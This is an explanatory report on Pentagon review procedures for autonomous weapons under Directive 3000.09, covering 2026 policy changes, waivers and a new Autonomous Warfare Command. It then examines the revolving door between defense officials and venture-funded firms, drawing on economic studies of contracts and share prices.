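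The company can build prototypes, and the Army can fire them on a test range, before any senior official approves the weapon. Formal development begins at "Milestone B," a decision point in the purchasing process, for the largest programs and after the preliminary design review for smaller ones. A venture-funded firm that builds first and sells later may therefore have a working drone before the first senior review. The directive calls for both rounds of review if the Pentagon will develop a weapon and then field it, which suggests that a finished commercial drone might need only the second round, in which the research under secretary has no vote.

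The Army then has to classify the weapon. Its staff can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which brings together policy, legal, testing and military staff, whether the drone needs senior review, but the group advises only on request. If the Army decides a weapon is exempt, it must document the reason.

The directive's flowchart has four questions, and a "yes" to any of them would exempt the drone from senior review. One is whether an earlier approval covers the drone or the Army intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The answer is no, because the drone is new and "any tank in this square" is a general class of target. The answers to the other three are also no, because the drone does not defend a base or a crewed vehicle, does not defend other drones, and has a lethal warhead. The Army must therefore ask for approval.

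If the Army instead planned for a soldier to confirm each tank on a screen before the drone attacked, or for the operator to assign it one particular formation of tanks, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and exempt. Either plan could use nearly the same hardware, so whether three senior officials consider the drone depends on how the Army describes the way soldiers will use it.

The Army sends its request to the Under Secretary for Policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The working group helps with the review, and the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates the legal review. All three officials must approve the drone, so any one of them can hold it up. The directive has no procedure for breaking a deadlock, so a disagreement would presumably go to the deputy secretary or the secretary.

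After development and testing, the drone goes through the second round of review. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must verify that its safety features work, that operators are properly trained, and that somebody will monitor it for new causes of failure. If they approve, the Army can give the drone to combat units, and a commander decides when and where to launch it within the limits of the approval.

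The Army might later want the drone to hunt trucks, or to search a city instead of open country. The drone would need a new review if its targets, software, mission, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. No numerical test defines a substantial difference, and the Army would be the first to judge whether a software update amounts to one.

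### Waivers

In cases of urgent military need, the Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries may ask the deputy secretary to waive senior review. A waiver covers the approvals and the points officials must verify, but the directive's separate testing rules and human judgment standard still apply, so on paper a drone would still need realistic tests. The directive sets no time limit on waivers.

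Congress has made waivers easier to detect. Under the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of issuing one, explaining its reasons and how long it expects the waiver to last. An earlier act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than it expected.

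### The January 2026 strategy and "any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth sent the Pentagon's senior leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors an AI strategy that cites President Trump's policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI (Department of War, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues quote its line "speed wins" and a statement that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment." Alignment is the extent to which an AI system does what its designers and users intend.

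The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless the requirement comes from a statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so this power, taken literally, could reach parts of it, even though the directive provides only for waivers by the deputy secretary. A public record of the board's decisions would show whether it has ever tried to waive any part of the directive.

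Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Hegseth also ordered a new contract policy requiring suppliers to let the Pentagon put their AI models to "any lawful use." A company that accepts this term cannot use the contract to keep its model out of target selection, as OpenAI reportedly did in the drone swarm contest. The law and the Pentagon's own policies would still limit how it uses the model. No treaty or US statute specifically bans autonomous weapons, so the supplier would depend heavily on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on such uses, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February and March.

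### Memorandum 11 and the missing update

On June 5, Trump signed a broader order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the order as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI.

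The memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive should change. Its general policy directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." But it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems that are reliable and controllable, which it defines as allowing people to monitor a system and take corrective action. An official could cite the memorandum to support either a shorter review or a stricter test.

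The memorandum's instructions on suppliers are more definite. Companies must not be able to disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though an agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help with national security work, which could create more part-time positions for people from the industry.

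By early December, three months after the deadline, no updated directive was publicly known, though the Pentagon could have revised it without publishing the change. The defense policy act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so members of Congress could learn of a change before the public does. Without a new text, nobody outside the government can tell whether the administration has loosened the human judgment standard, moved an approval to another office or left the review unchanged.

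Before the deadline, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth a letter on June 12 with six questions and asked for answers within two weeks (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops, and whether enemies might deliberately trigger accidents to turn allies against US bases. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops such weapons for the Pentagon, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He had not received a reply when NOTUS interviewed him a week later. Horowitz was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should put the human role into law.

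### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee took up that idea in its draft of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on June 10. According to Liang, the draft would put the directive's review process into law and add detail on what human judgment involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop an attack and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. The weapon would also have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses. It could not use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

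The Republican majority accepted this language, most of which came from a Democratic bill. The Senate draft still endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The main change would be that only Congress could amend the rules, which a defense secretary can now change because they are in a directive. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive them once they were in statute. The draft does not directly address the deputy secretary's waiver power, so it is unclear whether that power would survive.

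The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would allow a year to update the policy and require procedures to identify the person responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. In the summer, Liang was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate language.

The act for fiscal year 2026 has already created a committee, led by the deputy secretary and the Vice Chairman, to plan for advanced AI, with a report due in January 2027. It also ordered a common method for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, due in June 2027. Assessments are mandatory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting program used by one small unit could be exempt, even if its errors were dangerous.

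### Fewer people to check the weapons

The Senate draft would give the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation a larger role in checking autonomous weapons. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. Even if the directive's testing standards stay the same, the office would have fewer people to read test plans, visit trials and challenge a service's conclusions.

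The Pentagon also moved in 2025 to close offices that worked on reducing civilian casualties. Closing them removes people who could have told senior reviewers how strikes go wrong, for instance when a targeting list is out of date. It does not remove an approval step, because the directive gives those offices no vote in senior review.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on September 30 would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands direct forces in operations, while the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip them. Hegseth wants the new command to have some of the services' powers as well. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous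 Warfare Command*).

Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs partner, took leave from the Defense Innovation Unit to run Project Agincourt, the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo that West and his deputy issued on November 30 and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They plan to discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December, propose a four-star commander to the president by January 7, and have the command ready for its first operations by October 1, 2027. The command needs authorization from Congress, but the memo suggests that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

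Hegseth had also created a post over the summer to manage the Pentagon's offensive and defensive unmanned systems, according to Williams (2026) in *Under new management*. It is not yet clear how the new post and the command will divide the work.

The command's position under Directive 3000.09 is also unsettled. The services now develop and test autonomous weapons and submit them for review, and combatant commanders must use them as the reviewers approved. A command with both sets of powers could request a weapon, test it and use it. Special Operations Command already combines these roles, and the directive gives its commander the same duties as the service secretaries. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman and the other reviewers would still have to approve the new command's weapons unless the update changes that. But the command would need to persuade fewer people outside its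 own chain of command before a weapon reached the reviewers.

### Where one official's judgment can matter

- A service official decides whether a weapon is semi-autonomous, defensive or close enough to one that reviewers have already approved. A mistake here, or a generous reading, can keep the weapon from ever reaching senior review.
- The Under Secretary for Policy issues the guidance on applying the directive, appoints the working group's chair and votes in both rounds.
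- The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering votes before formal development and oversees the thresholds that weapons must meet in tests.
- The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment votes before fielding, when delay may be most expensive for the manufacturer.
- The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs votes in both rounds and is the only military officer with a vote.
- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can reject a test plan as unrealistic, but only for programs under that office's oversight.
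- The deputy secretary can waive senior review on grounds of urgent need.
- The defense secretary can rewrite the directive, set the terms on which the Pentagon buys AI and delegate powers to the new command.
- A commander in the field chooses the area, the time and the conditions in which to launch an approved weapon.

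## How could a career move change a policy decision?

An under secretary might vote to approve a drone that chooses which tanks to attack, then a year later join a venture firm that owns part of the company that makes it. He may have voted for the drone in the hope of getting the job, or because he already owned a stake in the company. The firm may have hired him for his knowledge of the Pentagon, regardless of how he voted. He may have come to share the founders' view of war after years of dinners and demonstrations. Or the defense secretary may have appointed him because of his longstanding support for more autonomous weapons.

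Researchers call the idea that officials do favors for firms in exchange for jobs the quid pro quo hypothesis, and the idea that firms hire former officials for their expertise and contacts the knowledge hypothesis. All five explanations lead to the same vote, but they should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | When decisions would shift | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
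| A favor traded for a later job (quid pro quo hypothesis) | Before the official leaves, mostly once a job is in prospect | The official treats the future employer better than its rivals, and the advantage ends when he leaves | He was just as lenient with companies that never hire former officials |
| A financial interest kept while in office | From the first day in office until he sells or withdraws | His decisions follow his holdings, even toward strictness if that raises their value | His decisions stay the same after a sale |
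| Knowledge and contacts sold after leaving (knowledge hypothesis) | After the move, fading as contacts retire and rules change | The new employer gets through reviews faster under the same rules | The employer did equally well before hiring him |
| A shared outlook (cultural capture) | Gradually, with no jump on arrival or departure | Officials with no stake and no job offer lean toward the industry, and more so the more they see of it | Officials who rarely meet the industry decide the same way |
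| Selection of people who already agree | On appointment | He held the view before he had any tie, and appointees without ties decide the same way | His position changed after he acquired the tie |

Katic (2015), in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies*, found that makers of genetically modified crops got better results from the Department of Agriculture while a future employee still worked there, and that the advantage disappeared after the move. Expertise doesn't easily explain this pattern, because the company would have gained it only when the official arrived.

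### How a job can reward a favor

An official cannot sue a company that breaks an unspoken promise to hire him. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows how officials and companies could still trade favors for jobs. In its model, a government relies on an expert to find out whether a company's product is dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the company gains 10 from selling the product, an unsafe product does 30 of harm, and one product in five is unsafe. The expected harm is 6, which is less than the company's gain, so a government with no evidence either way would approve the product. An expert who finds that the product is unsafe can therefore do the company a favor by leaving the finding out of his report.

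When the company later hires the expert, the next expert and other officials can see that leniency is rewarded. A bribe can't show them this because it has to stay secret. Neither side needs to mention a deal, so an investigator who looks for an explicit one may find nothing. The company can also plausibly say that it wanted the expert's skills.

Trading a favorable decision for a later job only works if the company expects to deal with the agency again and cares enough about the future to keep its side. A large contractor that has dealt with the same purchasing offices for decades fits this well. A drone startup may face senior review only once or twice before it is bought or runs out of money, so it has less of a reputation to protect. Venture firms last longer than the companies they own because they raise one fund after another, and an official might reasonably expect that being friendly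 to startups in general will lead to a job somewhere in the industry. But each firm has a reason to leave it to the others to reward the official. Favoring a whole industry is therefore probably a less reliable way to get a job than favoring one contractor, though it is also much harder to detect.

In the Pentagon, the equivalent of a missing finding might be a failed trial played down in a test report, or a software update that a military service describes as too small to need a new review. The final vote would look proper because the senior officials would be judging the evidence they were given.

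### Why the hope of a job might make officials stricter

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, predicts that the prospect of an industry job gives officials a reason to regulate more aggressively. A company wants to hire able people but cannot observe ability directly, so it judges an official by how he handles its case. He can show his ability by catching a problem that a less able colleague would have missed. Che adds that the industry knowledge officials build up to make themselves employable can also make them better at their current work.

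An engineer at a test range who discovers that a drone's software mistakes buses for tanks at dusk has shown a skill that every drone maker needs. A senior official needs no such skill to refuse approval for every autonomous weapon. Che's argument therefore applies better to testers than to the officials who vote in senior review, and better to companies that need engineers than to a fund that wants introductions.

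Che also finds that a government may gain by tolerating some collusion. An inspector who hopes to be rewarded for keeping quiet about a problem has to find one first, so he looks harder. Some of these deals fall through, and some of the problems then come out. This is a bad trade-off for weapons, because a single hidden flaw can kill people.

Officials' concern for their reputation can also make them lenient toward companies. *Squawk and Capture* (Leaver, 2001) describes a regulator with a short term in office who wants to look competent to future employers. The company knows this and exposes the regulator's mistakes only when a decision goes against it, so the regulator learns to decide in its favor. Senior Pentagon appointees often stay only two or three years. A company whose drone they reject can tell Congress that they are leaving troops without a weapon that works. If they wrongly approve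 a drone, the company has no reason to complain, and they may have left office before the drone fails.

### What a stake might be worth

In a hypothetical case, a fund owns 5 percent of a drone maker whose value rises from $2 billion to $10 billion after the Pentagon decides to field autonomous drones in large numbers. The fund's stake goes from $100 million to $500 million, a gain of $400 million. Carried interest of 20 percent on that gain is $80 million. A partner entitled to 2 percent of the carried interest gets $1.6 million.

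An under secretary earns roughly $200,000 a year, so the partner's share equals about eight years of the official's pay. A founder or investor who personally owned 5 percent of the company would gain the whole $400 million, or 2,000 years of that pay. A junior partner's and an owner's incentives differ so much that it makes little sense to group them both as "investor ties".

The sum leaves out a good deal, and most of it makes the partner's incentive smaller:

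- The company might have reached $10 billion anyway. If a looser rule raises the chance of that outcome by ten percentage points, and the company would otherwise stay at $2 billion, the rule is worth $160,000 to the partner on average. An official with only an even chance of getting the partnership would be looking at $80,000.
- Startups sell new shares as they grow. If the fund's 5 percent shrinks to 4 percent on the way, its gain falls to $300 million and the partner's share to $1.2 million.
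- The carried interest may be years away, and losses on the fund's other companies can wipe it out.
- For an official who wants to leave, getting the job and its salary may matter more than the fate of one drone maker.
- A fund with stakes in several drone makers would gain from all of them if a rule helped the whole field.

The calculation also leaves out an official's sense of duty and fear of prison or disgrace. It shows what an official could gain, but not whether the gain influenced them.

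A partner who enters government and keeps a share of the carried interest has a financial incentive from his first day, even without the prospect of a job offer.

### What a former official sells

Someone who has sat through senior reviews knows which test results the reviewers ask about and whom to call when a request stalls. They also know that a drone needs no senior review if a soldier confirms each target, and can advise a company to design its controls to require that confirmation. The company's products may then pass more quickly without any change in the rules or the votes. The public may gain if this advice leads to a safer drone, but it loses if the company learns to describe the same drone in a way that avoids scrutiny.

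A person's contacts can be valuable to a company even if the person has no technical knowledge. Norm Coleman, the former senator whom Hegseth made vice chair of the Defense Policy Board, registered as a lobbyist for OpenAI in March 2024, according to Responsible Statecraft's *VC/DC*. A company that hires a former senator is presumably paying for his knowledge of Congress.

Zheng suggests in *The revolving door* that officials may also shape rules to increase demand for the expertise they will later sell. Such officials would prefer flexible standards to sharp limits, and complicated rules to simple ones, because companies pay for help with flexible or complicated rules. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" creates work for advisers because it needs far more interpreting than a fixed maximum error rate would. But the vague wording also has an official rationale, since circumstances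 differ. Zheng offers the theory as a possibility for others to test. If it holds, the revolving door could produce more procedure around autonomous weapons, whereas critics usually expect less.

### Cultural capture

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) asks why American bank regulators so often sided with banks in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Many of them seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. Kwak suggests that this belief may have come partly from cultural capture, in which officials come to favor an industry through their social relations with it, without a bribe, a job offer or a better argument.

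Kwak describes three routes of influence. People trust those they see as members of their own group, copy people of high status even when the status has nothing to do with the subject, and avoid disappointing people they meet often. In one experiment he cites, researchers called some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz but in fact almost at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also tells of a bank executive who introduced himself to a stranger during a visit by the new consumer protection bureau. The stranger, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

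Kwak expects the effect to be strongest where officials and industry people resemble each other and mix socially, where the industry has high status and a public purpose that officials share, and where the questions are technical. Much of this fits defense startups. Their founders are rich and famous, and they say they are protecting the country, which is also the Pentagon's job. An official who cannot judge whether a targeting program will work in unfamiliar terrain may take the word of someone he knows and admires.

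Kwak's account of bank regulators does not fit the Pentagon perfectly. Military officers have a strong identity and status of their own, so a colonel may be less impressed by a founder than a bank examiner is by a banker. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who mostly arrive wanting to protect the environment and are harder to win over. The Pentagon's operational testers, whose job is to find faults, may be more like the environmental staff, and Hegseth's order to halve their office would leave fewer such people involved in decisions.

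Removing the financial incentive would not necessarily change an outlook that an official shares with a company. Kwak observes that an official who favors a company out of self-interest would switch sides for a better offer, but one who has adopted the company's worldview may not know where he got it.

The theory of cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning each has more than enough causes to explain it. He thinks the evidence is occasionally plain, as when a Securities and Exchange Commission official, arguing for restraint in a case against Goldman Sachs, wrote sympathetically of "good people who have done one bad thing". Even in this example, Kwak allows that the commission might have lost the broader case one of its lawyers wanted to bring.

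### What is different about venture money

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, applies a similar idea to the military in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), arguing that venture capital changes how armed forces think as well as what they buy. About 6 percent of venture deals produce 60 percent of the returns, so each startup has to aim for enormous growth and show some every 12 to 18 months, when it asks investors for more money. Defense startups have traditionally sold to large contractors for only one or two times their earlier value, while software companies sell for ten or fifteen times theirs. The big profits therefore depend on the startup becoming large enough to sell shares to the public, which requires the Pentagon to buy quickly and in bulk.

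Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped build the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, complained that its usual contracts took 18 to 24 months. A startup could go through a whole round of fundraising in that time with nothing to show. (Shah is now a managing partner at a venture firm, Shield Capital.)

Venture firms also tend to invest in a kind of weapon and own stakes in several companies that make it. Schwarz cites reporting that former officials at these firms press the Pentagon to fund emerging technologies in general. The lobbying records that Responsible Statecraft collected for 2023 are similarly broad. Shield AI lobbied the Pentagon on "issues around autonomy and artificial intelligence", and Anduril lobbied Congress on "unmanned and autonomous systems". These descriptions don't show which rules, if any, the companies wanted changed.

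Whether an investor bets on one company or the whole field affects who would object to a decision that favors the investor. When one company wins a contract unfairly, its rivals lose money and can go to court, as SpaceX did against the Air Force in 2014 and Palantir against the Army in 2016. If the Pentagon loosens its rules for all autonomous weapons, every company in the field may gain, and none has a reason to sue. The people most likely to lose are civilians and soldiers near the weapons, who take no part in the decision. Schwarz makes a related point about who is harmed by disruption.

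Her evidence that military thinking has changed consists largely of defense officials and advisers repeating ideas common in the tech industry. In 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, told an audience at an Andreessen Horowitz event that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars". The Defense Innovation Board urged the Pentagon that year to embrace risk and reward mavericks. The Replicator program's short timetable also suited startups.

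There are several reasons to doubt that career moves changed policy on autonomous weapons. Hicks also said that the law and the Constitution must never be broken. Drones were already changing the war in Ukraine, and Pentagon planners could have drawn their own conclusions without an investor's help. In June 2023, thirteen investors and technology companies wrote to the defense secretary asking for modernization, better incentives for technology firms and money to carry new products through to production. None of their four recommendations concerned limits on autonomy. Rebellion Defense failed to get its Pentagon funding despite Eric Schmidt's backing. The Pentagon also kept senior review when it reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, after venture investment in the field had doubled.

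Schwarz concedes that the military may need more agility and that some autonomy may bring an advantage in combat, and she writes that belief and strategy are hard to tell apart among venture investors. Her account of the financial pressure is persuasive. Her claim that this pressure has changed military norms is weaker, because borrowed phrases do not show whether the change came from investors or from the wars and rivalries of the time. The Quincy Institute's *How VC is Busting the Military Industrial Complex* (2024) goes further and predicts that the new weapons will create demand for battlefields to test them on, although Ukraine's demand for drones, at least, came from Russia's invasion.

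These career moves could even help the Pentagon get better weapons. In *Behind the Revolving Door*, Salant (1995) modeled public utilities, which must invest heavily before they know how regulators will treat them. In his model, letting officials move into the industry can improve companies' performance because it supports cooperation between the two sides over time. A startup that builds a drone with its investors' money before the Pentagon has promised to buy any is in a similar position. Salant's model concerns investment, though, and doesn't address how autonomous the drone should be.

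### Why selection makes the cause hard to show

Policy can loosen after investors join the Pentagon without their career moves having caused the change. Suppose a defense secretary thinks that senior review takes too long and appoints ten officials who agree. Six of them come from venture firms, where that opinion is common, and all ten vote to shorten it. A reporter could accurately write that every former investor voted for the investors' interest, and a scholar could accurately write that policy loosened when the investors arrived. But the vote would still have been ten to nothing if the secretary had appointed ten people with the same opinions and no links to industry.

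In this example, the four officials without ties can be compared with the other six. If both groups vote the same way, the ties probably made little difference to the votes. If the four are more cautious, the ties may matter, although the four may also differ in other ways, such as having spent longer in uniform. Something each official wrote before any career move would also help. A Marine who argued for autonomous weapons in a staff college essay ten years before joining a drone company did not form that view because he owned its shares.

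Investors may still have influenced policy even if officials were selected for opinions they already held. An official may have formed the opinion during ten years at a venture firm, in which case cultural capture happened before the appointment. Investors may also have advised the secretary on whom to choose, or persuaded him in the first place that reviews were too slow. The industry would then have heavily influenced the votes, even if officials' finances in office had no effect. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of his work was distinguishing cultural capture from ideology. He also accepted that presidents from Ronald Reagan on appointed officials who had favored looser financial rules long before they came to Washington.

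Katic found that the firms with the worst records at the Department of Agriculture were the most likely to form ties with its officials. If weaker drone makers are also more likely to hire former officials, a company may benefit from hiring one and still do no better than its rivals.

Statisticians can sometimes get around these problems when there are thousands of similar decisions, as with patents or medicine purchases. Senior review involves a handful of officials and a small number of weapons, and much of it is secret. If the votes shift after a few appointments, the cause could be any of the five, or a change in the weapons under review.

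## What do studies of government contracts find?

Researchers have the most data on contracts. The US government signs millions of them, and public records give the winner, date and price of each. Economists can match those records with the careers of former officials and check whether a company sells more to the government after hiring one.

### Sales before and after a hire

Emery and Faccio's *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, the broadest study, traced the careers of 420,153 people who held top jobs at 12,869 American firms between 2000 and 2018 to find those who had earlier worked at any of 187 federal agencies. In an average year, about half of the firms had at least one such person, and 18 percent had someone who had joined within two years of leaving an agency. More of these recent hires came from the Pentagon than from any other agency. Half of the recent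 hires had started the new job within about five weeks of leaving the agency.

Emery and Faccio then ran an event study, which lines up firms by the date of an event, here the hire, and follows them through the years before and after it. For example, if an aerospace firm hired a former Air Force official in 2010, they would compare its chance of winning an Air Force contract in 2011 with its record at the Air Force in 2007 and earlier. They also account for any lasting closeness between the firm and the agency, such as neighboring headquarters; the firm's good and bad years with all agencies; and changes in what the agency buys from the firm's whole industry. If the Air Force bought more from every aerospace firm in 2011, they would not attribute that increase to the hire.

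In the years after hiring someone who had recently left a government agency, firms were 74 to 87 percent more likely to win a contract from that agency. The average firm had only a 2.75 percent chance of winning a contract from a given agency in a given year, and the hire was associated with an increase of 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points. The table gives the increase in each year, first for all firms and then for a narrower test that pairs each hiring firm with a similar firm that never made such a hire. Asterisks mark figures that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

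| Year | All firms (percentage points) | Paired with similar firms (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the hire | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| One year before | +2.1* | +1.4 |
| Year of the hire | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| One year after | +2.2* | +2.5* |
| Two years after | +2.4* | +3.1* |
| Three or more years after | +2.0* | +2.1 |

The narrower test matches firms by industry, size, profitability and market valuation. Firms in that group started with a 5.6 percent chance of a contract, and the later increases were roughly 38 to 56 percent of that. This is probably a better estimate of the change for the kind of firm that hires officials.

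Emery and Faccio also looked at people who joined a firm more than two years after leaving government, typically 14 years. The firms' sales to these people's old agencies did not rise. This suggests that firms benefit from recent contacts and current knowledge, since a former official's general ability would not disappear in a few years. But when someone hired soon after leaving government later quit the firm, its contracts did not fall by a statistically significant amount, although one might expect a drop if that person had been bringing them in.

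The event study cannot separate the effect of a hire from that of another change involving the same firm and agency at about the same time. For example, a company might develop a radar that the Air Force wants and hire a retired Air Force colonel to help sell it. The company would win more Air Force contracts after the hire, but mainly because of the radar. Emery and Faccio call their main findings descriptive for this sort of reason.

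### The year before the hire

Firms were already 75 percent more likely to win a contract in the year before the official joined them. The quid pro quo hypothesis predicts a gain before the move, while the knowledge hypothesis predicts one only afterward.

A contract can also lead to a hire even when no favor is involved. A drone company that wins its first Army order in March may recruit a retired colonel in September because it needs someone who understands the Army's paperwork. A company that expects to sell more to the Army over the next five years may hire one for the same reason. Contract records would look the same in all these cases.

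Emery and Faccio tested whether officials were trading favors for jobs. In their narrower test, the rise in contracts in the year before the hire shrinks to 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. They also looked at presidential appointees, who have more power to do favors and might be most tempted when they are about to lose their posts after an election. They found no clear rise in contracts before the hiring of appointees who joined firms in the year after a presidential election. Tests of firms in more corrupt states and of firms that had misstated their accounts found no sign of favors either. They conclude that favors for jobs are not the main reason for the revolving door.

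The test of appointees is too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate could be off by chance, is about nine percentage points, more than four times the rise it was meant to explain. The test also leaves out the mid-level program and contract managers who made up most of GAO's 2021 count.

The same timing makes the knowledge hypothesis harder to prove. In the test of all firms, nearly all of the increase came before the official joined. The narrower test offers better evidence that the official contributed something, because the extra chance rises from 1.5 percentage points in the year of the hire to 3.1 two years later.

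### A proven favor

Darleen Druyun was a senior purchasing official in the Air Force when it arranged to lease a fleet of 767 refueling planes from Boeing. She inflated the price, which came to $23.5 billion, and gave Boeing confidential information about a competitor. In return she got a well-paid job at Boeing. The company fired two executives over the affair in November 2003. Druyun pleaded guilty to a corruption felony and received a nine-month jail sentence.

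Her case provides details missing from the statistics. She had power over the price, one company gained from her decision, and she admitted the crime. It proves that a Pentagon official can trade a favor for a job, even on a purchase worth billions that many other people are watching.

But this case can't show how often officials do such favors. That would require knowing how many did them and how many had the chance. GAO found that about 35,000 senior and purchasing officials left the Pentagon over six years in the early 2000s. One conviction among them could mean that corrupt deals are extremely rare, or that most go undetected. Investigators are also more likely to catch officials who negotiate a job while still handling the company's business than those who are merely lenient in the hope of a job.

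### Higher prices after the contract is signed

When a firm hires a former official, it may cost the government money even if the official never did the firm a favor in office. Emery and Faccio examined about 10.6 million contracts to see how often the price went up after signing. Firms with an official who had recently left government in a top job renegotiated 2.10 percent of their contracts upward, compared with 0.86 percent for firms without one. Their increases were also larger, averaging 238 percent of the original price instead of 188 percent.

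In a summary of the research for the website ProMarket, Emery and Faccio suggest how this could work. A firm can bid low to win a contract, then ask for more money once the agency depends on it. Someone who recently worked at the agency knows who decides on these requests and what arguments they accept. The pattern appeared in fixed-price contracts, which agencies mostly use for simpler purchases, and there was no clear effect in contracts that reimburse the firm's costs. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that firms hire former officials to handle complicated projects, which often need more money for good reasons.

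The study's estimate of the total cost is nearly $30 billion over 19 years. Multiplying how often prices rose by how much they rose gives an average increase of 1.6 percent of contract value for firms without a recent leaver and 5.0 percent for firms with one. Firms with recent leavers signed contracts worth $813 billion, so the difference of about 3.4 percentage points comes to about $27.5 billion.

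This figure is probably too high. The averages give a small order for spare parts the same weight as a billion-dollar program. In Emery and Faccio's results, large contracts, which make up most of the $813 billion, have much smaller percentage increases, although agencies renegotiate them more often. The calculation also assumes that the former officials caused the whole difference, and it counts every price increase as a loss, although an agency sometimes pays more because it has asked for more. The finding that firms with recent leavers renegotiate more often is more reliable than the dollar total.

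The total covers the whole federal government, but the Army, Navy and Air Force were the three largest buyers in the data. The low-bid tactic might also suit venture-funded companies that sell finished weapons at a fixed price, though nobody has tested whether they use it.

### Stock prices when an executive joins the Pentagon

Emery and Faccio studied only people who had left government. In *The Value of the Revolving Door*, Luechinger and Moser (2012) studied moves both into and out of government, but only at the Pentagon. They listed all 383 people whom presidents from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama had chosen for Pentagon posts that need Senate confirmation. For those with recent ties to a publicly traded company, they checked how its share price changed when the choice became public.

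The two economists measured abnormal returns, meaning the part of a share's movement that the market does not explain. If a share that normally moves in line with the market rises 1.8 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is 0.8 percent. Across 85 announcements that someone with ties to a company would take a Pentagon post, the abnormal return averaged 0.82 percent on the day. For a company worth $20 billion, that is $164 million. The average was 1.20 percent when the news was a surprise, and it was higher for the most senior posts.

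Several checks support the result. Luechinger and Moser repeated the calculation for dates 30 to 150 trading days before each announcement and found no unusual movement in the shares. The gain was nearly as large when they subtracted the movement of the company's whole industry, so investors seem to have expected a benefit for the particular company, beyond any good news for arms makers in general. In 13 cases a nominee withdrew or died, and the company's shares fell by about half a percent, but with so few cases a fall of that size could easily happen by chance.

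The gain was similar when a company hired someone who had left the Pentagon, at 0.79 percent on the day across 85 announcements. This result is weaker and depends partly on a few unusually large movements.

Luechinger and Moser find it hard to think of any explanation except conflicts of interest, but they say their results do not prove wrongdoing by any official. Other explanations are possible. A president who wants more submarines may choose an executive from a company that builds them. The company's shares would then rise because investors learn about the president's plans from the choice, even if the executive withdraws from every decision about the company. Investors can also be wrong. Luechinger and Moser cite an earlier study that found no significant movement in the shares of companies tied to Vice President Dick Cheney, the former head of the oil services company Halliburton, after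 important news about him.

This method will not work for most venture-funded weapons companies. Anduril, for example, is not on the stock market, so it has no daily share price. Its value is set when investors agree on a price for new shares. These agreements are often many months apart, and many other things change in between.

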